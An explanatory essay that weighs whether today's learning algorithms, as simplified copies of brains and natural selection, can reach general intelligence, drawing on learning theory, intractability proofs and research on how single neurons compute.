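# Are today's learning algorithms too simple a copy of the brain and of evolution to reach general intelligence?

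## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the part of computer science that builds systems that improve through data. The programmer supplies a learning algorithm, a procedure that changes the system's internal settings in response to data so that it does better at a task, rather than writing out every rule the system follows. Two well-known families of learning algorithms began as imitations of nature. Artificial neural networks, the basis of current chatbots and image recognition, started from a rough model of how nerve cells adjust their connections, and evolutionary algorithms started from a similarly rough model of natural selection.

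Researchers have long disagreed about how far such sketches can go. The goal in dispute is general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform across the whole range of tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. One argument that the sketches will not get there runs like this:

1. Brains and natural selection are the only processes that have, as far as anyone knows, produced general intelligence.
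2. The leading learning algorithms copy a small part of each.
3. General intelligence needs some of what the copies leave out.
4. So these algorithms will fall short of general intelligence.

The first two premises are fairly safe, though anyone who thinks an existing AI system already has general intelligence will reject the first, and so the conclusion. As for the second premise, engineers left the detail out on purpose. In a lecture at Google that VoiceTube transcribed, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos described the aim as a model of the neuron "as simple as we can provided it's enough to learn". He considered the chemistry of the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, unimportant for this purpose. Some general principles still carried over. CBMM's *The Deep Learning Revolution*, a lecture on the history of the field, identifies two features of brains: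 very many slow units (about 100 billion neurons in a human brain, working in milliseconds) and dense wiring, with thousands of connections for each neuron in the cortex.

The argument therefore depends on the third premise. A copy can leave things out and still work well. An aeroplane has no feathers and does not flap, yet it flies faster than any bird. But Otto Lilienthal's gliders left out something that mattered. They had curved wings like a bird's, but he could steer them only by shifting his body, and he died in a crash in 1896. Wilbur Wright noticed that birds twist the tips of their wings to keep their balance, and the Wright brothers built that twist into their own machines. Nobody could have worked out which omissions mattered just from a list of the differences between birds and aeroplanes.

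A defender of the third premise therefore has to name a missing part and give a reason to think it matters. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, for example, points to objectives, the quantities that a learning system is trained to improve. According to the interview summary in Web Directions' *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he hypothesizes that evolution encoded many specific objectives for different brain areas and stages of development, and that these help explain how people learn so much from so little data.

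### How the simplified algorithms work

A biological neuron receives electrical signals through its synapses, some strong and some weak. If the combined charge passes a threshold, the neuron fires and sends a signal on. An artificial neuron keeps the outline of this. It adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The w's are weights, which correspond to synapse strengths, and b shifts the threshold. The weights and b are the unit's parameters, the numbers that learning adjusts. In the version that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s, f gave 1 if the sum passed the threshold and 0 otherwise. A common choice today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which gives 0 for a negative sum and otherwise returns the sum unchanged. Antikythera's *Learning*,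 a chapter by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, compares this to a real neuron, which can fire often, seldom or not at all, but not at a negative rate.

Engineers arrange artificial neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Without the function f, the extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With it, a network with enough units can approximate virtually any function. The early modellers included f, and leaving it out would have severely limited what networks can compute.

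Even if a network can represent the right function, training still has to find the right parameters, and the standard method is gradient descent. A single ReLU unit with inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.4 and −0.4, and b fixed at zero outputs 0.2. If the correct answer is 1, the error is 0.8, and its square, a common training objective, is 0.64. Using calculus, we find that the slope of the squared error is −1.6 with respect to the first weight and −0.8 with respect to the second. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight slightly reduces the error, and the first weight has twice the effect. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step downhill, in proportion to its slope. With a step of one tenth of the slope, the weights become 0.56 and −0.32, the output rises to 0.4, and the squared error drops to 0.36. Training repeats this over a great many examples.

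In a large network, the slopes are hard to find. A unit in the middle affects the answer only through the units that come after it, so it is hard to tell how much it contributed to an error. The credit assignment problem is the problem of deciding which connections to change, and in which direction, after a success or failure. Backpropagation solves it for artificial networks by working backwards from the output to compute how much each parameter contributed to the error. According to Domingos, the networks of the 1960s lacked such a method, and the field grew quickly once David Rumelhart and others supplied one in the 1980s.

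An evolutionary algorithm improves solutions without using slopes. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random strings of 0s and 1s that stand in for DNA. The program tries each candidate on the task and gives it a score, called its fitness. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The program splices parts of two parents together to make a child, flips a few bits at random to imitate mutation, and repeats the process with the new population. Domingos told the Google audience that researchers have used this method to evolve working designs for radio receivers and amplifiers.

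Genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza developed, applies the same loop to whole programs. It represents each program as a branching tree of operations and makes children by swapping branches between two trees. Domingos illustrates this with a swap that produces Kepler's law that the length of a planet's year is a constant times the square root of the cube of its distance from the sun.

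The economist Jason Collins (2017) explains in *Pedro Domingos's The Master Algorithm* that backpropagation starts from one random guess and improves it in steps, within a structure that the designer chose. A genetic algorithm instead keeps many competing guesses and can find the structure too. It can also make big jumps, but many of the new guesses it produces are useless.

### Domingos's universal learner

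The most direct challenge to the argument in its strongest form comes from Domingos's book *The Master Algorithm* (2015). Its central hypothesis is that "a single, universal learning algorithm" could derive all knowledge from data, including knowledge that nobody has yet. Given enough data and computation, it could acquire any learnable knowledge or skill. In a passage that strategy+business' *One Algorithm to Rule Them All* quotes, Domingos asks for "enough of the right kind of data", and in Fast Forward Labs' *Interview with Pedro Domingos* (2015) he added that the algorithm should take existing knowledge as a second input. In that interview, he also compared the algorithm with Alan Turing's universal machine. Before computers, few people imagined that one machine could do entirely different jobs. The Master Algorithm would be universal for learning from examples, as Turing's machine was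 for deduction.

In *Prologue to The Master Algorithm*, Domingos sorts machine learning into five schools, each with its own candidate for a general-purpose learner. Two take nature as their model. The connectionists reverse engineer the brain and propose backpropagation, while the evolutionaries simulate natural selection and propose genetic programming. The other three build on logic, probability and analogy. Domingos thinks that each candidate is good at some things and poor at others, and that the real Master Algorithm would have to combine their strengths.

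The book offers several arguments that such an algorithm exists, two of which concern this dispute. One comes from neuroscience. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a similar structure throughout, although different regions handle sight, hearing and touch. These regions may therefore learn in the same way, though neuroscientists disagree about this. An experiment on ferrets offers some support. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) rerouted signals from the ferrets' eyes into the brain's hearing pathway. Groups of cells that respond to visual orientation, normally a feature of the visual cortex, then appeared in the auditory cortex. Michael Nielsen, in the *Appendix* to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, calls the result astonishing but limited as evidence, because the map of these cells was more disorderly than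 usual and the tests of what the ferrets could see were crude.

Domingos's second argument is that evolution may be an even greater learning algorithm than the brain, since it produced the brain, the body and every living thing. If repeated variation and selection produced all of these, a computer running the same process might do so again.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (SIAM News, 2015) that the arguments in Domingos's book use words such as "single", "universal" and "algorithm" in different senses, and so support different conclusions. His main example is the appeal to a uniform cortex. Later in the book, Domingos considers a Master Algorithm that runs several very different algorithms and combines their votes. A uniform cortex would be evidence against that design. This seems right, so the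 neuroscience argument, if it works, favours one simple procedure over a combination of five.

Even so, both arguments have some force as existence proofs. The brain is a physical object that learns an enormous variety of things, so at least one physical procedure for doing so exists. Anyone who accepts that computers can reproduce what physical procedures do should accept that a program could do the same. But this reasoning covers the whole brain and the whole of natural selection. It applies to a simplified copy of either only if the copy keeps the parts responsible for the result. A sceptic can use the same two facts to show how much remains to be copied. Domingos does this himself for evolution. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 49*, he imagined a supercomputer that could simulate a billion years of evolution using today's model of how evolution works. "It would fail," he said, because there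 are mechanisms that biologists do not yet understand.

The two facts are also less independent than the first premise makes them look. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) distinguishes an outer algorithm, natural selection, from the inner algorithm it produced, the brain. Natural selection arrived at human intelligence by building a learner. An engineer who copied that learner would not need to repeat the process that built it, so being a poor copy of evolution would keep today's algorithms from reaching general intelligence only if they were also a poor copy of the brain.

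The human genome holds far less information than a description of the brain's wiring would. Nielsen estimates that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and even a coarse description of them would take about 70 quadrillion bits. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions, or 250 million bits. If half of that concerns the brain, the difference amounts to about 25 million words of English. Chimpanzees are clever too, so the shared DNA arguably counts as well, but the whole human genome is still only about 6 billion bits, some ten million times less than the wiring. The genes therefore cannot list the connections, and must instead lay down a general plan and rules for development and learning. This suggests there is less to copy than a full wiring diagram, but it does not show that present algorithms contain the right rules. Nielsen leans towards believing in a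 simple algorithm for intelligence, though not one that would fit in a thousand lines of code. He contrasts this with the view of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

Domingos's hypothesis says that some universal learner exists, which could be true even if every current algorithm falls short, so it is not a defense of today's systems. He told Fast Forward Labs that the unifying theory would come from ideas people had not had yet, and the notes to Eye on A.I.'s *Can AI Ever Reach AGI?* (2025) list "why deep learning alone won't achieve AGI" among his topics. (Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers.) The missing piece he stresses there is reasoning by analogy, and engineers might supply the ideas it requires without adding any more biology.

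### Three claims about falling short

The conclusion that the algorithms will "fall short" can mean at least three things, depending on how one reads "needs" in the third premise.

The strictest version of the argument, the impossibility claim, is that simplified algorithms cannot reach general intelligence however much data and computation they get. One system built and trained by these methods that could learn and perform across the whole range of human tasks would refute it. Failures are much weaker evidence, since a larger system may succeed where a smaller one failed. Defenders need either a proof, of the kind that learning theory sometimes provides, or good evidence that improvement stops as systems get more data and computation. They should also say beforehand which algorithms they mean. If engineers added a memory modelled on the brain's and the system then succeeded where larger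 versions without it had failed, the result would support the third premise.

The efficiency claim is that simplified algorithms can reach general intelligence but need far more data, computation or energy than a brain does. Some replies to the impossibility claim don't refute this one. Agüera y Arcas notes in Antikythera's *Ourselves* that networks of highly simplified neurons can in principle approximate networks of complex, realistic ones. The simplified networks have to be larger, though, and the theorem sets no limit on the resources they need. A simplified learner that reached adult skill with roughly the experience, computation and energy that a person uses would count against the efficiency claim. The comparison also depends on what counts as the brain's training. A newborn child inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection, and the brain looks much less efficient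 if that is included.

Finally, under the scope claim, simplified algorithms reach human level in some kinds of task and stay below it in others. If that gap persisted at every scale, the impossibility claim would also be true, because general intelligence covers the whole range of tasks. The scope claim requires only that the gap persist in systems people can build. It would be weakened if more data and computation alone brought the lagging tasks up to human level, with no missing part restored. Its defenders have to name those tasks in advance, because otherwise they could drop each one from the list once a machine masters it. Domingos's prologue names two problems, building domestic robots and curing cancer, but as examples of what he expected the Master Algorithm to help solve.

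## Whether theory rules simple algorithms out

A proof would be the strongest support for the impossibility claim. Learning theory has theorems about what no learner can do, and the most famous, the no-free-lunch theorem, is simple enough to check by hand.

### No free lunch

In a simple example, every input is a string of three bits and the correct answer is 0 or 1. There are eight inputs, from 000 to 111, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for answering them. A learner sees the correct answers to five inputs and has to predict the other three. Eight of the 256 rules fit what it has seen, one for each way of filling in the three missing answers.

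Suppose it predicts 1 for all three. All three predictions are right under one of the eight rules, two are right under three rules, one is right under another three, and none are right under the last. That makes 12 correct predictions out of 24, or 50%, and any other set of predictions gives the same total. Averaged over all possible rules, a learner that looks for patterns does no better than one that tosses a coin, or one that picks whichever answer looks less likely.

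David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s. They rule out a learner that beats guessing in every conceivable world. But the calculation doesn't depend on how the learner works, so a human brain would also average 50%. People do better than that in ordinary life because the world has regularities that a random draw from all possible rules would usually lack. Objects persist, and things that look alike tend to behave alike. Every useful learner, including the brain, has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and it succeeds where those patterns match the world's.

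Biases can be simple. Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. Researchers believe that these networks learn easily from photographs because that structure suits natural images. A sceptic can still argue that brains have much better biases than today's algorithms do, but that claim is about our particular world and needs evidence from it. The theorem does not refute Domingos either, since he asked only for an algorithm that learns whatever is learnable, but it does mean that his algorithm would need a bias.

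### Representing a solution and finding one

Optimists can also cite a 1989 result. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, showed that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough units. The reason is easy to see for ReLU units and a single input. Subtracting one shifted ReLU from another gives a ramp that rises and then levels off, and adding enough small ramps, some going up and some down, can approximate any continuous curve.

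Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who hold that general intelligence in machines is impossible, accept this result. They write in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that representational capacity is not the bottleneck. They object that even if suitable parameters exist, gradient descent may never find them with limited data.

The three-bit task shows how wide that gap is. A network with eight hidden units, one to recognise each possible input, can represent all 256 rules. After five examples it can still represent all eight of the remaining rules, and its capacity gives no reason to prefer any of them. The number of units this design needs also doubles with each added bit, so strings of 300 bits would need 2³⁰⁰ units, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

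Turing completeness raises the same problem. A system is Turing complete if, with unlimited memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Nearly all programming languages have this property, and so do some idealised neural networks whose outputs feed back in as inputs. If a generally intelligent program is possible, it could be written in Python, but knowing this doesn't help anyone write it.

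### Universal learners on paper

A universal learner needs a way to choose among all the possibilities it can represent. Ray Solomonoff published one in 1964. His method predicts the next bit of a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the sequence so far. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method drops the programs whose output does not match the sequence, and the rest vote on the next bit:

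M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

probability that the next bit is 1 = M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, since simpler explanations count for more. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, and the method always predicts whichever bit has more weight behind it, the method can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, and each mistake at least halves the total, because at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that have now failed. The true program never fails, so the total can never drop below that program's weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

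A similar bound holds when the source is partly random. If the shortest program that describes the source is K bits long, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up, on average, to at most about 0.35K over the entire sequence.

The no-free-lunch theorem still applies. The method is biased towards worlds with short descriptions. Most sequences have no short program, and on those it does no better than guessing. The choice of programming language also matters, because it can add a fixed amount to K.

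Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action in 2000, with an agent called AIXI. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and weights each by its length, as Solomonoff did. It calculates the expected total reward of each plan across all those programs, then takes the first step of the best plan. It repeats the calculation after each observation. AIXI has no guarantee as strong as Solomonoff's, because an agent can do something irreversible before it has learned enough to avoid it.

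Nobody can run either method, because some programs go on forever without printing another bit and no general procedure can identify all of them. Hirahara and Nanashima note in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that Solomonoff's approach therefore cannot be a finite algorithm. Hutter described a computable version of AIXI that limits candidate programs to l bits and t steps, but each action takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. Programs of up to 300 bits again outnumber the atoms in the observable universe.

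Hirahara and Nanashima construct a much faster method related to Solomonoff's. If a program that takes t steps generates the data, their algorithm predicts its output in time that grows only as a power of t. This assumes that some fast algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. Most computer scientists would expect this assumption to be false, because a predictor this good would break modern encryption, which needs fast programs whose output nobody can predict. People cannot predict such output either, so general intelligence does not require the ability to do so.

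Solomonoff induction and AIXI can each be defined in a few lines, with nothing taken from biology, so an algorithm can be universal in principle without biological detail. Anyone who argues that simple algorithms are not enough therefore has to show that they cannot reach general intelligence with a feasible amount of computation.

### The intractability proof

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five co-authors make the boldest attempt to show that theory rules simple algorithms out. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from data about human behaviour. The paper makes her job as easy as possible. She has perfect samples of situations paired with what people do in them, and she may use any method, including ones not yet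 invented. The paper also grants that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.

Her program A only has to satisfy this condition, with a probability that is itself allowed to be low:

Pr[A(s) is something a person might do in situation s] ≥ chance + ε

ε can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. The program must also fit within a length limit, K, which represents the available memory. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that no efficient method can solve it. A method counts as efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. A running time of 2ⁿ grows too fast to qualify.

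The proof uses a second, more artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies labelled strings of bits, a length limit and a promise: either some fast program within the limit labels every string correctly, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to tell which. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists.
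2. Give it the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run it many times, and test each program it produces on fresh samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, but that problem is known to be intractable, so the method in step 1 cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that attempts to reach human-level complexity will consume astronomical resources, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human-like. They accept that building a mind is possible in principle, so their conclusion is a very strong form of the efficiency claim: building one would take so many resources that it is impossible in practice.

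Guerzhoy replies that steps 1 and 2 of the proof concern different problems. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but step 2 uses the method on whatever strings Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those strings. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn from every source of data that a fast program could generate, which learning theorists had long accepted.

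He also shows that the mathematics still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet". Yet neural networks learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that became a standard test of image recognition. The same reasoning would also "prove" that no efficient method can learn the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

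The proof leaves out the structure in the data. Someone's chess moves have to obey the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities at every scale. A learner whose inductive bias suits that structure may succeed where a search through all possible programs would be hopeless. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has ruled out such a bias for the whole of human behaviour. This reply seems decisive against the proof as it stands.

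One possible repair to the argument is that people can carry out any algorithm step by step, so human behaviour includes the hard cases after all. Guerzhoy doubts this, because working memory is small and people need pen and paper for anything long. Including the written steps in the data makes learning easier, while hiding them may make the task unreasonable. For example, the learner might have to predict the output of someone encrypting messages with a secret random key, which no human observer could do either.

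The length limit is another weak point. The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from a theorem in Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. In the cases the theorem covers, finding a rule that fits the data is easy because it only requires solving simultaneous equations, but deciding whether any such rule has a program below the limit is hard. An engineer who could use a longer program would have no trouble with these cases. Other cases would remain hard even without a limit, provided that modern cryptography is secure.

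### Children, evolution and the proof

Children watch other people and come to behave like them within about twenty years, learning from far messier samples than Dr. Ingenia's. If thinking is computation, as the paper assumes, then a child is a computational process that learns human behaviour. It is hard to see how this could happen if human behaviour were intractable to learn by "any means or methods".

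A child starts with what natural selection has built in, but an engineer can build things into a machine too. The theorem also applies to methods with good starting points. If a good starting point is enough for a child, it might be enough for a machine.

Evolution also had to find the starting point. Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability concerns what selection can reach in a realistic number of generations, but van Rooij and colleagues have a better defence available here. Natural selection never had to match behaviour specified in advance. Whatever it produced in our lineage counts as human, so it never solved AI-by-Learning. But this defence also helps engineers, because a system could be generally intelligent without acting as people do.

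Children and evolution don't strictly contradict the theorem, which is about worst cases and how the resources needed grow with problem size. But they are evidence against reading it as a result about human behaviour in particular. The theorem also doesn't support the idea that today's algorithms leave out too much biology, because it applies to every possible method, including a brain simulation that includes every synapse.

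### Does the proof survive October 2026?

Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack efficient algorithms, so calling this one intractable requires an assumption. Because his proof uses randomness, the assumption must be that efficient algorithms cannot solve every problem with quickly checkable solutions, even using random choices. This is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P does not equal NP, and most experts believe both.

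In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises it as the claim that Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, takes exponential time in the worst case. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves a standard version of this problem with n variables in a time of 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n.

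That can still be far too slow to count as efficient. For example, at n = 10,000, an algorithm that takes 2 to the power of the square root of n steps needs about 10³⁰ steps, while one that takes n³ steps needs 10¹². *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation does not show that P equals NP. The refutation also does not affect the assumption behind the intractability proof. It does remove one reason for saying that the number of steps must grow exponentially, rather than just faster than any fixed power of n.

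The episode also shows the risk of basing forecasts on theorems of this kind. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is no different from exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer. A statement about how running time grows as inputs get ever larger can be true and still be irrelevant to every problem of realistic size. Hardness results have the same limitation, so even a repaired version of the intractability proof would need numbers before we could draw any conclusion from it about the next few decades.

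### Are organisms more than algorithms?

Some biologists think algorithms would fall short of general intelligence however much computing power they had. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that organisms can find truly new uses for things, an ability that no algorithm has. An organism has to keep itself alive, so it has goals of its own, and these lead it to notice affordances, the opportunities for action in its surroundings. An engine block is part of a car, but it could also serve as a paperweight or crack a coconut. Nobody can list all such uses in advance or deduce each one from the others. Algorithms can't discover them, they argued, because an algorithm can work only within a space of possibilities defined beforehand.

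The argument's weak step is its claim about the space of possibilities. A robot arm has a fixed set of motors, and its programmer does fix which commands each motor accepts. But the number of possible command sequences is astronomical, and some of them crack a coconut with an engine block even though no one ever listed that use. The human body also has a fixed set of muscles. Even if the uses of an object are impossible to list, a system that tries things out and learns from the results may still be able to find them. Whether it would find them in a reasonable time again depends on how much computation the search takes.

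In later work, including a 2024 paper with several colleagues on what they call relevance realization, Jaeger focuses on an earlier step. Before anyone can apply a rule, something has to pick out what matters from a world that isn't already divided into neat problems. Jaeger argues that this cannot itself be a formal procedure, because every formal procedure starts from a choice of what to include. This fairly describes how engineers work, since they choose the data and the objective, but it doesn't follow that the physical process by which an animal picks out what matters can't be simulated. A system also doesn't need its own goals to be generally intelligent in the sense used here, which concerns what it can learn and do.

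If organisms turned out to be more than algorithms, even the most detailed simulation of a brain would fail along with simplified learning algorithms, because it is still an algorithm. Adding the missing biology back in software would be pointless, which is awkward for anyone who thinks simplification is the problem.

People who think a brain simulation could work often cite the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture about physics. They think nobody can obtain the equations for the brain's behaviour or measure the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They don't claim that the mind is non-physical, or that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable given the right equations. They may well be right about copying a particular brain. But parents produce new brains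 without any such model, and an engineer who wants a system that can do what people do doesn't need to reproduce anyone's particles.

Landgrebe and Smith's more general argument is about data. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run matches the average over many separate runs. They borrow a non-ergodic example in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average across many gamblers grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a starting dollar has become about $131 on average, but a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a cent. They argue that human life is non-ergodic in a much more complicated way, so the situations in which a system is used will always differ from those in its training data, and good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

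The lack of a guarantee is a real problem, but it doesn't show that learning is impossible. A learner that watched enough rounds of the gamble would work out both multipliers and could predict the typical gambler's ruin. Solomonoff's error bound holds for any source that a program can describe, whether or not it is ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is far simpler than a real complex system, and say that real complex systems lack the recurring patterns that learning needs. But people have to cope with the same systems. Someone born in 1950 learned from one stretch of history and then had to live through a different one. No brain could have learned from the past unless it held useful information about the future, and if it did, Landgrebe and Smith still have to explain why only a living thing could extract it.

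## What a biological neuron does that an artificial one does not

No theorem rules out simple algorithms, so a defender of the third premise needs evidence that a particular missing part matters. The neuron is an obvious candidate. Artificial neurons are usually compared with the pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, which does much more than pass a weighted sum through one function.

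### What the formula leaves out

In its basic form, an artificial neuron turns one set of numbers into another number and then starts afresh. A pyramidal cell communicates in spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long, and the charge from each incoming spike leaks away over tens of milliseconds. Two inputs that arrive together can therefore make the cell fire when the same two inputs further apart would not. The simplest common model that includes this is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

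rate of change of voltage = (input − (voltage − resting voltage)) / leak time

When the voltage reaches a threshold, the model neuron spikes and its voltage resets.

The formula also has no equivalent of dendrites, the branches that receive most of a cell's input. A branch can produce a local spike before any signal reaches the cell body. This depends largely on NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that pass current freely only when the voltage around them is already raised. The combined effect of neighbouring inputs can therefore exceed the sum of their separate effects. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes this as coincidence detection. In effect, each branch applies a threshold to its own inputs, and the cell body applies another to the results.

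Artificial neurons can have negative weights, which are a crude form of inhibition. In the brain, the position of an inhibitory synapse also matters, because the synapse can silence one branch of a dendrite without affecting the others. Biological neurons also come in many types that respond at different speeds. A circuit that combines fast and slow cells can compare the current signal with one from a moment earlier, which is how flies detect motion.

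Other signals work more slowly and over larger areas. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin change how strongly many neurons respond, so the same wiring can behave differently in a hungry animal and a full one. Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons, and some of them also affect computation, though they were long seen as support tissue. In young zebrafish, glial cells called astrocytes spend several seconds adding up evidence that swimming is not moving the fish forward, then make it stop trying for a while.

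Engineers have rough substitutes for several of these features. Recurrent networks carry information from one moment to the next, and many networks contain units that multiply one signal by another, much as a neuromodulator turns a response up or down. Researchers have measured dendrites more carefully than any other feature that artificial neurons leave out.

### How large a network imitates one neuron?

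*Dendrites and Efficiency* describes an early measurement by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel in 2003. They found that predicting a pyramidal cell's average firing rate takes an artificial network of at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London took a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, fed random spikes into synapses all over its dendrites, and recorded its output. They then trained artificial networks to predict whether the cell would spike in each millisecond, given the input up to that point.

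As a check, the researchers first imitated a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which took a network with only one hidden unit. Imitating the pyramidal cell took seven layers of 128 units each. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, this network rated the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a single hidden layer of 128 units did equally well, so most of the depth was needed to imitate the effects of those receptors.

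*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers to imitate one cortical neuron. ELSC's *In the Spotlight* puts this at 600 to 900 artificial neurons. Human neurons may need more, since *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of a given size imitate them less accurately than they imitate rat neurons.

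But these figures depend heavily on which network is used to imitate the neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues called their measure an upper bound because their training might have missed a smaller network that would work as well. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* points out that their results barely improved beyond four layers. Their network also kept no memory from one millisecond to the next, so it had to compute the cell's state from the recent input each time.

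*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a model with a better-suited structure. It stores a set of internal values that fade at different rates, and updates them using a small network with one hidden layer. A second version first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch does. Both versions matched the same simulated cell with far fewer parameters. The last column of the table below compares each model with a plain artificial neuron that has the same 1,278 inputs.

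| Model of the cell | Parameters | Multiple of a plain artificial neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10 million | about 8,000 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | about 200 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | about 40 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,000 | about 6 |

A pyramidal cell is still much more than a weighted sum. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer from their model of such a cell, its predictions became much worse, and the model needed between 10 and 20 stored values to predict accurately. But the claim that one neuron equals a deep network depends on the network chosen for the comparison as well as on the neuron.

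If several layers of artificial neurons can imitate a cell, they can replace it. The experiments also undercut the inference people often draw from them, that a cell can do something a larger network of simple units cannot. The argument holds only for what the simulation includes, and the simulated cell had no neuromodulators or glia and did not learn.

The sceptic has a more promising argument about learning. Every layer of the network that imitates a cell has adjustable weights, but in the cell itself, as Beniaguev and colleagues describe it, only the input synapses change, while the properties of the dendrites stay fixed. A cortex of such cells would be a deep network with most of its structure set in advance, an inductive bias that might let the brain learn from fewer examples. Some researchers also think that dendrites carry teaching signals. So replacing each neuron with a small general-purpose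 network could preserve everything the neuron can compute and still lose something that makes learning easier.

### Exclusive-or in a single dendrite

A single artificial neuron cannot compute exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. It stays silent when both inputs are 0 only if b is zero or less, and it fires for either input alone only if w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both above zero. Adding these last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Because b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

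Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found that human dendrites can produce a kind of calcium spike that nobody had described before. They recorded from living slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours, with one electrode on the cell body and another on a dendrite. The spike was largest when the current only just reached the threshold, and shrank as the current increased. In one cell, currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes into the dendrite made the cell body fire, while weaker and stronger currents did not.

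XOR requires a response that rises and then falls. The researchers showed this in a computer model of the cell, with two groups of 25 synapses on the same part of the dendrite. Either group alone triggered a large calcium spike, but both together produced only a weak one. Adding inhibition while both groups were active restored the large spike, so in this case inhibition made the dendrite more excitable.

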